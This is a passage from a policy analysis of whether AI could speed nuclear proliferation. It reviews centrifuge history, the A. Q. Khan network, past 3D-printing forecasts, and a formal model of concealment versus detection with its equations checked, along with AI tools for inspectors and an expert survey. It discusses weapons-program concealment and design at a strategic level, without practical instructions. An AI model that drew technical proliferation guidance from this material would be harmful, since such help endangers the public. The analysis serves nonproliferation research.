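Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues that much of the technical barrier is already gone. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examined the history of the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled equipment. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the work covered 21 programs and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". He argued that the technology had stayed the same while ordinary countries' industrial abilities had grown.

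One of the small teams was American. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) retells Kemp's account of a project that the US government funded at Union Carbide from about 1960. Within 15 months, a team of at most 15 people learned to make every component themselves and to run a group of connected centrifuges. But their machine drew on a Soviet design that the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe had helped develop and had just reproduced at the University of Virginia. They knew the design worked, and they had the resources of a large American company.

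Union Carbide's analysts also forecast how long other countries would need to build a centrifuge plant for a weapons program. In 1964 they estimated how much faster a country would build one if it had some knowledge of American work.

| Type of country | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast, without knowledge of US work | 1964 forecast, with some knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
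| Intermediate | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The last two columns come as close as anything in the historical record to an estimate of how much time technical information saves a government. The analysts believed it saved an industrial country three years out of eight and an intermediate country about two out of nine. They believed a country with little industry could make no progress with information alone. These were opinions rather than measurements, and the analysts had added three years to their own figure for industrial countries since 1960. But the pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that AI would most help the countries that start with the least.

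Kemp's research has mixed implications for AI. Small teams picked up the skills they needed, so tacit knowledge was not a large barrier, at least for a simple centrifuge. But if almost any state could already build one, AI has less of a barrier to remove, though it could still make the job faster or cheaper, or let fewer people do it. Building a centrifuge is also not the same as building a bomb. Kemp points out that most of the countries he studied did not go on to build weapons and seem satisfied with having the capability. He wants governments to pay more attention to why states seek weapons.

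He makes one large exception. A state "must know how to run a research and development program", and internal politics and bureaucracy seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. The political scientist Jacques Hymans had argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that many weapons programs were slow mainly because they were badly managed. Alexander Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) cites Hymans's book and other research as evidence of a wider pattern. Non-military regimes built around a single ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other regimes but succeed less often, because they govern their programs poorly.

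Montgomery uses Pakistan, which did get the bomb, to show how outside information and bad management can together slow a program. The engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, didn't explain why the designers chose particular materials and dimensions, and described a design Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up its own plans for a simpler machine to follow the stolen ones. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, against an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programs also competed with each other, and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

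Khan then supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. He later said that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Because all of his customers needed the same parts, Western intelligence agencies learned what to look for. They penetrated the network, and in 2003 they tracked a cargo of parts from the factory and stopped the ship carrying it to Libya. North Korea had more success because it chose a better design and made the parts at home, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and so didn't depend on Khan's centrifuges. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed proliferation.

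That goes further than the evidence. Governments that look for outside help tend to have weaker industries, as Montgomery says, so Pakistan might have been slower than average with any design. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Iran's enrichment program, which grew out of Pakistani technology and stayed largely secret until 2002. By May 2025, American intelligence estimated that the country was less than a week from having enough uranium for a bomb. Khan's help may have given Iran a poor start, but it isn't obvious that Iran would have moved faster without it. The safer conclusion is that a set of plans saved much less time than people expected.

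### An earlier forecast: 3D printing

Ten years ago specialists were making similar predictions about 3D printing, or additive manufacturing, in which a machine builds a part in layers from a digital file. Like AI, it was a commercial technology with civilian and military uses, it was spreading quickly, and it would be hard for governments to control because files are easy to copy. Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe raised this possibility in a 2015 article, *3-D Printing the Bomb?*. Grant Christopher wrote the same year that the technology challenged nuclear export controls.

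In 2017 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons complex, warned that improved 3D printing could "create new and worrisome pathways to nuclear weapons" (quoted in Volpe's 2019 article on the Carnegie Endowment website). The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, speculated that countries might use 3D printing to move towards a bomb more quickly, easily and secretly.

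Others were less worried even then. Montgomery cites Amy Nelson's *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation* (2015) for the point that governments already controlled exports of some of the metal powders a proliferator would need. In their report on an April 2018 Stanley Center workshop, whose chairs included Volpe and Christopher, the organizers called the risks "mostly theoretical at this point" and judged that export control bodies were ahead of the problem. In the 2019 Carnegie Endowment article, Volpe wrote that defense experts still struggled to explain what the technology would do. He cited the strategist Bernard Brodie's Cold War warning that changes in the tools of war can look extraordinarily important and still have little effect on strategy or politics.

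Since then, no country is publicly known to have reached a bomb, or come much closer to one, through 3D printing. There were nine nuclear-armed states in 2015, and there are still nine. Montgomery writes that there is no evidence that the technology has raised the risk of proliferation by states or anyone else. However, his source for this is a 2017 study of 3D printing and do-it-yourself communities, which is old and mainly concerns hobbyists. A government that printed parts for a secret plant would also keep quiet about it. The forecast has not visibly come true, but nobody has shown it to be wrong. The people who made it mostly said "could" and gave no dates.

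Drawing on a 2017 German parliamentary assessment, Montgomery attributes the slow progress to trouble with large components, low speed, manual work before and after printing, and uncertainty about how printed parts behave. Operators also needed a good deal of tacit knowledge. Printing still left much of a program open to detection. A building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges, and orders for unusual powders can alert intelligence agencies as orders for metal tubes once did. He expects advanced nuclear powers such as the United States to benefit most.

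AI could revive the older forecast if it supplied some of the skill that printing requires. In a survey of its own work, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) in California describes a report in which Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, Robert Shaw and Miles Pomper warned that generative AI might make printed components for weapons of mass destruction simpler to build. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that combining AI with printing raises new proliferation concerns and that existing export controls leave critical gaps. These are warnings about what might happen, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies complained in its survey that the hype around AI had "yet to yield significant empirical research" on its good or bad uses in nonproliferation.

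The disappointing record of 3D printing is a weak basis for predicting what AI will do, particularly because AI can help with many more tasks. But the more alarming forecasts about 3D printing described what the printers could make and paid less attention to everything else a government would still have to do, and forecasts about AI could make the same mistake.

### Is AI harder to absorb, or easier?

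Montgomery builds the history into a general argument that new technologies tend to have small net effects on proliferation. He divides their spread into four stages:

- **Diffusion**: new users get access to the technology, which other countries can limit with export controls, monitoring or sabotage.
- **Adoption**: they put it into production or widespread use, which takes skill, money and a suitable industrial base.
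- **Integration**: they change their existing systems to make use of it. A program built around one way of producing material may find it hard to switch to another.
- **Stabilization**: other countries try to contain or reverse the effects, for instance by strengthening norms, building confidence or negotiating arms control.

A technology can stall at any stage, and success tends to provoke a response. Governments tightened export controls in response to the discovery of Iraq's secret program, and again after the discovery of Khan's network. Montgomery borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" to describe how such reactions cancel out much of the original change.

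He writes little about AI in particular. He thinks that at first glance it helps inspectors more than proliferators, though he mentions that it could speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts or create fake images and documents as cover for a program. He does not consider language models that teach engineers or answer their questions.

Allison and Herzog reply that Montgomery's comparison relies on hardware, which was complicated and needed specialists. General-purpose AI, they say, is already in wide commercial use, so most governments would have people who know how to work with it. They add that AI is improving and spreading faster than earlier technologies and can automate the transfer of tacit knowledge.

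They have the stronger argument about adoption. A ministry does not need a new laboratory or a foreign training course before its engineers can ask an AI model questions, and the models have become more capable and more familiar since 2025. Pakistani engineers working from Khan's stolen plans had no way to ask them why a part had a certain thickness. An AI model might have worked out the reason or suggested how to find it, although it might also have been wrong.

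The reply is weaker on integration. A government can know how to use a chatbot without knowing how to fit one into a secret, compartmentalized program, or how far to trust it on work where mistakes delay the program by months. Montgomery's argument also depends on how fast other countries can respond. Allison and Herzog think those countries may respond too slowly, and their formal model is based on this idea.

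The analogy with Ukraine's drone-racing hobbyists shows how quickly a government can turn civilian skill to military use. But the hobbyists already had almost exactly the skill the army needed, flying small drones well. They could see at once whether a flight had succeeded, and a crash destroyed only a cheap drone. People who use AI at work have a skill that a weapons program could use, but very few have worked with plutonium or enriched uranium. The analogy supports the claim that a state could find capable AI users, but it gives little evidence of how far those users would get.

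The claim that AI passes on tacit knowledge matters more, and Allison and Herzog offer less support for it. They say that advanced models may compress tacit knowledge, but one of the two works they cite is a philosophy article about whether language models have such knowledge themselves. A model could have tacit knowledge and still be unable to pass it on to a machinist. Herzog has continued to take the danger seriously. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), Shaw, Herzog and Potter write that AI companies' decisions about releasing advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction.

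### Three things called tacit knowledge

People use "tacit knowledge" for several different things, and AI's prospects of supplying it differ for each. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". That includes both facts that nobody has bothered to write down and skills that nobody could write down. Historians also use the term for an organization's ability to make many specialists work together.

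AI seems most likely to help with **unwritten facts**, such as the reasons for Urenco's choice of materials, which the designers could presumably have explained. An AI model can often reconstruct such reasons from general engineering or collect hints from scattered publications. It can also help a team record what its members learn, so that new recruits don't repeat their mistakes.

It does less well with facts that somebody had to measure. Dennis reports that US laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapon designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War. Their special ability was judging what a seemingly small design change would do. They worked alongside a testing program, and according to research Dennis cites, 10 to 30 percent of American nuclear tests served to check computer codes rather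 than a particular weapon. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the codes did not replace human judgment. That was in 1995, and those codes only calculated. A modern AI model might learn some of this judgment from a laboratory's records, but a new nuclear state has no such records.

Manual skill is the kind of knowledge that AI is least able to supply. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. An AI model with a camera could watch a trainee, point out errors and explain why a part cracked, which might prevent many failed attempts. The trainee would still need practice, suitable equipment and material to practice on.

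Another way around the need for manual skill is to build the skill into a machine. Dennis cites PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. AI and robotics could speed up this kind of automation in many industries. But companies developed PCR machines because thousands of laboratories wanted them. A government that needed a machine for delicate work with weapons material would probably have to develop it alone, and its engineers would first have to learn what the machine should do.

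AI's effect on **organizational coordination** is harder to judge. AI could help a poorly run program keep track of its work, but the failures that Hymans and Montgomery describe come from how rulers treat their programs. Better software would not have made Pakistan's leaders supervise Khan, for example. Similarly, managers might use AI to find that a plant is a year behind schedule, but this is of little use if nobody dares tell the president because the plant's director is a favorite.

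AI could also help such a government indirectly by reducing the number of people it has to manage. If 30 engineers with AI could do the work of 150, the government would have fewer rivalries to settle and fewer people who might defect or leak secrets. The small centrifuge teams Kemp describes make this at least plausible for some tasks. Past programs don't show how large the reduction could be, because they all relied on people for skilled work.

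How much AI would help depends on which kind of knowledge a country lacks, and countries with past weapons programs usually lacked more than one. Khan said his Libyan and Iranian customers lacked infrastructure, trained manpower and know-how. AI might now provide a good part of the know-how and stand in for some of the trained manpower, but those countries would still have had to build the infrastructure.

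## A formal model of AI, concealment and detection

Montgomery expects other countries' reactions to cancel out much of what a new technology gives proliferators. Allison and Herzog doubt that those countries will react fast enough to AI. Companies improve AI continuously because it earns them money, while inspectors and intelligence agencies have tended to get better tools in bursts, after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program or Khan's network.

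Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of a race between hiding a weapons program and finding one, to explore where that difference could lead. It was published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in September 2025. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Herzog works, reports that the research won the Society for Risk Analysis's Best Paper award for that year. The model is the only one of its kind in this debate, and it quantifies a risk that other specialists describe in words. Allison and Herzog call it a heuristic for organizing the analysis, not a forecast.

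### Two scores and the gap between them

The model has two scores. P(t) measures how well a government can hide a weapons program in year t. It rises with proliferation-enabling technologies (PETs), which are tools that make building or hiding a program easier, such as AI, 3D printing and simulation software. D(t) measures how well the rest of the world can find such a program. It rises with detection-enhancing technologies (DETs), such as satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records. The difference between the scores is the Relative Advantage Index:

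RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

In 2025, the model's year zero, P is 20 and D is 50, so the index starts at −30. The scores have no units. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect a general view that detectors are well ahead today, and they say the gap between the scores matters more than either number.

The hiding score follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs quickly and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

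Here g sets the speed of growth, and the ceiling of 120 represents physical limits, since even a perfect design tool cannot make material flow through a plant faster than the equipment allows. The detection score rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. These steps roughly match past gains from testing dust samples for nuclear traces and from routine high-resolution satellite images.

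A second formula turns the gap into the chance that the world detects an attempt:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 is the minimum detection rate, because an informer or a lucky break still exposes one program in ten however good concealment becomes. Above that minimum, the rate changes sharply with the gap between the two sides' scores. Detectors catch 98 percent of attempts when they lead by 10 points, 55 percent when scores are equal, and 12 percent when proliferators lead by 10 points.

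The model's last input is the rate of secret attempts, which Allison and Herzog assume is 0.05 a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. They reason that about ten advanced countries know the full process of making nuclear material but have not built weapons, and give each a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret program. Multiplying the attempt rate by the chance of escaping detection, then summing over ten years, gives R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade.

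### The slowest case, worked through

Allison and Herzog call their slowest case "Limited AI". They assume that language models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student and that enabling technologies keep the pace they had from 2000 to 2020, doubling about every three years. That makes g equal to 0.23.

The hiding score has to pass 55, the level of detection between years 3 and 7. Setting the two equal gives

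120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

so 5e^(−0.23t) = 120/55 − 1 = 1.18, and t = 6.27. Proliferators therefore draw ahead a little over six years after the start. The second detection upgrade arrives in year 7, but by then P has reached 60 against a new D of 59, so the upgrade shrinks their lead to one point without ending it.

For the remaining 3.73 years, the world misses about nine attempts in ten. Each of those years adds an average of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 undetected attempts, for a total of 0.17. Under the usual assumption that attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade is 1 − e^(−0.17), or about 16 percent. The model's average is half an attempt per decade, detected or not, so about a third of attempts go unnoticed.

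### Faster AI and better detection

Two other cases change only the speed of growth. "Disruptive AI" has a doubling time of 25 months and "Transformative AI" one of seven months. Allison and Herzog then rerun all three cases with what they call a moonshot, a large early investment in detection. The moonshot raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap.

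The same shortcut, 0.045 times the number of years that proliferators are ahead, reproduces all six published totals almost exactly.

| Case | Proliferators draw ahead | Years ahead, of ten | 0.045 × years ahead | Published R(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Year 6.3 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | Year 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | Year 1.1 | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
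| Limited AI, large investment | Not within ten years | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI, large investment | Year 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI, large investment | Year 1.4 | 8.6 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

So almost everything depends on when one curve crosses the other, and that date follows from the growth rates, the starting scores and the size of the upgrades, all of which Allison and Herzog chose. The finding that faster AI means more risk is built into the model, but the model does add a sense of how sensitive the outcome is to timing.

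The shortcut also gives the total a maximum of 0.45, which it would reach if proliferators led for the entire decade. The Transformative case is already near that maximum, so heavy investment barely helps there, postponing the crossover by only four months.

In the Limited case, Allison and Herzog write that the investment keeps detectors ahead for the decade and cuts the risk by about 98 percent. Both claims follow from their formulas, but the lead is narrow by year 10, when the hiding score P is 80 and the detection score D is 82. Without further upgrades, P would overtake D at about year 10.3. Allison and Herzog say the crossover never comes, which is wrong under their own equation because P keeps rising towards 120. Over a 12-year horizon, the same investment would appear to delay the crossover by about four years.

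They also argue that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. That holds in the Transformative case, although moving the first ordinary upgrade from year 3 to year 1 delays the crossover by less than two months. In the Disruptive case, doubling the size helps more. Detectors already lead throughout the first three years, so moving the upgrade earlier does not delay the crossover, whereas increasing it from 5 points to 10 delays the crossover by half a year.

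Allison and Herzog describe their main policy conclusion from these results as a strategic fork. If enabling technologies grow at a moderate pace, governments can contain the risk by spending early on detection. If growth is very fast, detection can't keep up, and governments would do better to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb or to restrict the technology itself, for instance through export controls or limits on releasing model weights.

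### When weak detection tempts more states

So far the number of attempts has stayed the same however good concealment becomes. Allison and Herzog think this is unrealistic, because a government that expects to get away with a secret program may be likelier to start one, and may also fear that a rival has the same idea. They add what they call opportunistic breakout. As the proliferators' lead grows past about 40 points, the attempt rate climbs from 0.05 a year towards a maximum of 0.20:

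attempts per year = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))]

A fourfold rise is meant to represent two or three extra countries deciding to try. The paper describes these settings as based on plausibility rather than precedent.

This changes the results far more than anything else in the model. The Limited case stays at 0.17 and the Disruptive case rises from 0.26 to 0.36, but the Transformative case rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt. Heavy investment in detection lowers the Transformative figure to 0.90, or a 59 percent chance.

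The investment now reduces risk even in the fastest case, by discouraging attempts rather than by catching more of them. By the end of the decade P is close to 120. D is 59 with ordinary upgrades and 82 with the investment, so the investment cuts the proliferators' lead from 61 points to 38. Detectors catch only one attempt in ten at either lead, but the attempt rate falls from 0.18 a year to about 0.12.

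It would be odd for deterrence to work that way, since a government deciding whether to start a secret program presumably cares about its chance of being caught, and in this part of the model that chance doesn't change. Allison and Herzog set the threshold at 40 because governments would have trouble judging small shifts in the balance. But under the detection formula, a lead of 10 points already lowers the chance of being caught to 12 percent. If states reacted to their actual odds, they would be tempted much sooner, and extra detection would do little to reduce the temptation once proliferators were well ahead.

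The basic idea is still reasonable. Narang's research shows that governments have often weighed the risk of exposure when choosing between hedging and hiding, so the number of attempts is unlikely to stay fixed as concealment improves. But most of the 1.44 comes from a guess about how much the rate of attempts would rise, and no historical episode shows whether it would rise by a tenth or quadruple.

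### Checking the printed equations

The printed paper has several errors, and some of them affect its advice. The first is a sign error in equation 2, the simple version of the detection formula. As printed, the equation makes detection more likely as the proliferators' lead grows, the opposite of what the text describes. Equation 5, the version with the 10 percent floor given above, has the correct sign. The published totals match equation 5, so the error appears to be in the printing of equation 2 and of an appendix formula that repeats it. It does not affect the results.

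The second slip is in the discussion of limitations, where Allison and Herzog write that raising the floor from 10 to 15 percent would halve R(10) in the fastest cases and barely change the baseline. Under equation 5, the chance that an attempt escapes detection is always proportional to one minus the floor. Raising the floor from 10 to 15 percent changes that factor from 0.90 to 0.85, which reduces the risk by about 6 percent in every case. To halve the risk, the floor would have to rise to 55 percent. The appendix reports that lowering the floor from 25 to 5 percent raises the risk by about a quarter, which agrees with the equation.

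Allison and Herzog name a higher floor as one of the two most effective remedies, and suggest sampling the air more widely for radioactive traces to raise it. Their equation supports this suggestion only if sampling could raise the floor by much more than a few percentage points.

The paper's text and its printed formula also disagree about the opportunity effect. According to the text, the attempt rate doubles only when proliferators are about 45 points ahead, but in the formula it doubles at about 33 points and is two and a half times the baseline at 40. Recalculating R(10) with the formula gives about 0.19, 0.42 and 1.34 for the three cases, instead of the published 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44, which presumably come from slightly different settings. The order of the cases is the same either way, so the discrepancy matters little if the model is used as intended, to compare assumptions. However,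 the paper is not precise enough to support quoting "a 76 percent chance" as a finding.

### What the scores leave out

The model's starting point is too favorable to detectors. Allison and Herzog say they tuned it to the IAEA's goal of a roughly 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, but at the opening gap of 30 points, their formula makes detection practically certain. The 90 percent goal also applies to material that inspectors already monitor, not to finding undeclared plants. This year the IAEA could not say exactly where Iran's plant at Isfahan was, even though Iran had declared it. Iran is keeping inspectors out, so the case is weak evidence about technology, but it does suggest that secret programs today have some chance of going undetected.

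The attempt rate is just as uncertain as the pace of AI. To support their figure of 0.05, Allison and Herzog count four secret efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. That gives about 0.11 a year, or 0.06 without the two they date to before 1991. At 0.11, every total without the opportunity effect would more than double, and the Limited case would come to about 0.37, nearly as high as the Transformative case at the original rate. The count also excludes any programs that remain undiscovered.

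The model treats an undetected attempt as a success. It leaves out the years a program takes, the chance that it fails through bad management and the possibility that inspectors discover it in its fifth year after missing it in its first. It also assumes that detection ends an attempt, but North Korea, which is on the list of detected programs, has had nuclear weapons for about two decades. The model can therefore be used to assess whether AI could help a government keep a program secret, but not whether AI would help it finish sooner.

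A deeper problem is that P combines building with hiding. The score is supposed to measure evasion, but most of the AI abilities that Allison and Herzog describe concern design, engineering and passing on know-how. A tool that speeds up warhead calculations does nothing to hide an enrichment plant, and weaponization was already the hardest stage to detect. Help with building could plausibly also help with hiding, since a program that needs fewer specialists, buys fewer foreign parts and runs in a smaller building would leave fewer traces. But the strength of this link varies by task, and using a single score means assuming that it is equally strong for all of them.

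Allison and Herzog acknowledge that politics enters the model only through the attempt rate. They leave alliances, rivalries and domestic pressures to future research. Bajema and Zarka treat intent as a separate question from capability.

### Can AI benchmarks stand in for proliferation capability?

The results depend on the growth rates. Allison and Herzog base the three-year doubling on the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery. For the 25-month figure, they cite Moore's law, the old pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, and the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. The time between those releases would be a doubling time only if o3 were twice as capable as GPT-4 in some measurable way, and they don't say what the measure would be.

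The seven-month figure comes from observations that some AI capabilities were doubling that often. It matches the original estimate by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it took a person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete at a given rate of success. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the trend, the time horizon of more recent models has doubled about every three and a half months.

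Putting the faster figure into Allison and Herzog's formula would change the results little. Proliferators would get ahead after about half a year instead of 13 months, and R(10) would rise only from 0.40 to 0.43, because the total without the opportunity effect cannot exceed 0.45.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that the earlier rate is from March 2024 to October 2025 and that the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

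Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

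If the hiding score in the Disruptive case grew twice as fast, proliferators would draw ahead in under two years rather than after 4.4, and R(10) would rise from 0.26 to about 0.36. But METR measured how quickly a company is improving its models, and its work does not show that a government's ability to conceal a plant would grow at the same rate. Doubling a model's time horizon from two-hour programming tasks to four-hour ones does not make a building half as visible or halve the number of suppliers who might talk.

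Other evidence suggests that benchmark progress carries over unevenly even within computing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on them. The models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The tests concerned AI research, but much of the work in a weapons program also gives slow or ambiguous feedback.

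Company data also show the gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmarks implied that models could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google did. The task length observed at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. This slower growth is a bigger problem for the model than the difference in task length, because the model uses benchmarks for their growth rate rather than their level.

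*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people needed for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's doubling time therefore seems a fairly reliable measure of how fast models improve at a certain kind of task, but it is doubtful whether it can be used as the growth rate of something else.

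This objection applies in both directions. The Limited case remains possible even though models have already passed its graduate-student level in mathematics and programming, because the case is defined by the growth of the hiding score, and concealment could improve slowly even if AI advances very quickly. One new capability, such as making a key component domestically, could also help a government hide its program more than any benchmark suggests.

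Nobody can settle this by watching events either. In the Transformative case, proliferators pull ahead 13 months after a starting point in 2025, so the crossover would already have happened or be about to happen. But no one knows how to measure P or D, and if secret programs had become easy to hide, the world might look much as it would if nobody had started any.

### Detection can use AI too

In the model, AI improves concealment every year, while detection stays the same until its next upgrade. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, give reasons to think AI could steadily improve detection too. Allison and Herzog list them among the optimists, which is only partly right, because their optimism is about how AI could help people look for weapons programs. The risks Pan and Cheng discuss mainly involve terrorists and other nonstate actors, and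 they are alarmed that anyone can now run and modify powerful open models without the developer seeing.

They give examples from several parts of that work:

- **Intelligence**: the US National Nuclear Security Administration has used AI for years to monitor other countries' nuclear activities. It is developing tools to spot secret production of nuclear material, illegal purchases and research that could serve a weapons program.
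- **Inspection**: two American national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, are developing an anomaly detector for reprocessing plants, which would alert IAEA inspectors to readings that could mean someone is diverting plutonium. The IAEA also sees a use for AI in reviewing its surveillance footage.
- **Export controls**: language models could help officials recognize controlled items, investigate buyers and look for anomalies in far more transaction records than people could read. Companies such as Toshiba already use machine learning to match customers' names against control lists.

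These uses have data that many proliferation uses lack. A government building its first plant has no operating records to train a model on, whereas inspectors have years of footage and customs agencies have enormous numbers of shipping records. Both still have few confirmed examples of cheating to learn from, so many of these tools look for departures from normal behavior.

Pan and Cheng think the main obstacle is money, since AI companies earn little by building tools for inspectors. They compare the danger from AI to pollution, which harms people who neither make nor buy the product. They propose a tax on AI products that rises with each product's assessed contribution to the risk, and credits for companies that fund nonproliferation work or build detection tools. They concede that nobody yet knows how to measure that contribution.

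If such incentives worked, detection might improve continuously instead of in steps. If D started at 50 but followed the same kind of curve as P, with the same growth rate and ceiling of 120, proliferators would never draw ahead. Even in the Transformative case, R(10) would fall from 0.40 to about 0.13. The remaining risk would come from the later years, when both scores are near the ceiling and detectors catch only about half of all attempts. There is no more evidence that detection grows as fast as concealment than that it moves in small steps, but switching from the second assumption to the first cuts the risk by two-thirds.

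Allison and Herzog discuss many of the same uses of AI in detection, but they doubt that institutions will adopt the tools quickly. They write that promising software can sit unused for years because governments worry about sovereignty, companies protect commercial secrets and agencies have to validate a method before they rely on it. An engineer in a secret program can use any answer that works, but an inspector who accuses a country of cheating needs evidence that will stand up to challenges from a hostile government. This is a good reason to expect some delay, though it applies more to the IAEA than to national intelligence agencies, which can use a tool without explaining it to anyone.

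Pan has since explored the subject further in *Next-Generation OSINT*, a *Nonproliferation Review* article on using machine learning to track nuclear and missile proliferation. OSINT, or open-source intelligence, draws on public material such as satellite pictures, trade data and scientific papers. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies says the article examines how AI is transforming this kind of monitoring. Public material matters here because researchers outside government can search it without waiting for a treaty body to approve a new method.

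NTI's *Signals in the Noise* makes a similar case about illicit nuclear trade. Smugglers use front companies and forged documents, but they leave traces, and the growing amount of public data creates new opportunities to find those traces with machine learning. However, a longer list of suspects is useful only if investigators can work through it.

Suppose, for example, that ten shipments in a million are illegal, and a program flags 90 percent of those and only 1 percent of the lawful ones. It will catch nine of the ten, but investigators will have to find those nine among about 10,000 false alarms. AI could also help check the flagged shipments, and combining several kinds of evidence would shorten the list. The suspected government can also adapt, by disguising heat from a building or splitting up its orders.

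AI can also analyze only the data that someone has collected. A model that reviews surveillance footage is useless once a government switches off the cameras, and a model that checks a plant's readings for signs of diversion works only if the operator supplies those readings. At Isfahan, better image analysis might help inspectors locate the enrichment plant, but Iran would still have to let them in.

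## What weapons experts answered in a year-long survey

Allison and Herzog chose the numbers in their model themselves. Another way to cope with missing data is expert elicitation, in which researchers ask many specialists the same questions and combine the answers. Bajema and Zarka used this method in the study that divides weapons development into five stages. Their report is dated September 2025, and the Vienna Center released it on 29 January 2026.

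### How the study worked

The study covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and looked five to ten years ahead. Bajema and Zarka began by reviewing the literature and interviewing specialists, and used what they learned to write a survey of about 150 questions. Respondents answered some questions on a scale and others in their own words. The results filled more than 200 pages. The team then held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed the findings, sketched plausible near-term scenarios and listed the trends behind them.

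Respondents saw the parts of the survey that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip questions. Most core nuclear questions received between 20 and 42 answers. The respondents' backgrounds included nuclear engineering, nonproliferation, defense and AI.

Bajema and Zarka prioritized specialists who advise or support government decision-makers. They considered much of the literature speculative and knew of few historical cases to study instead. Government advisers may also have seen classified assessments, but could not cite them to explain their answers.

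### The nuclear answers, task by task

The answers on nuclear weapons were mostly favorable to AI but cautious.

| Task | What respondents thought | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon design with predictive AI | Most agreed it can help, particularly with simulation, numerical codes and 3D modeling | Needs good data |
| Design work with generative AI | A modest aid, for example with components or enrichment technology | Less useful for specialized or classified designs |
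| Enrichment and reprocessing | Potentially helpful for optimizing and troubleshooting | Scarce data and complex processes |
| Manufacturing with 3D printing and robots | Incremental gains for non-nuclear components and some weapon parts | Doubtful for the most sensitive parts, such as plutonium cores |

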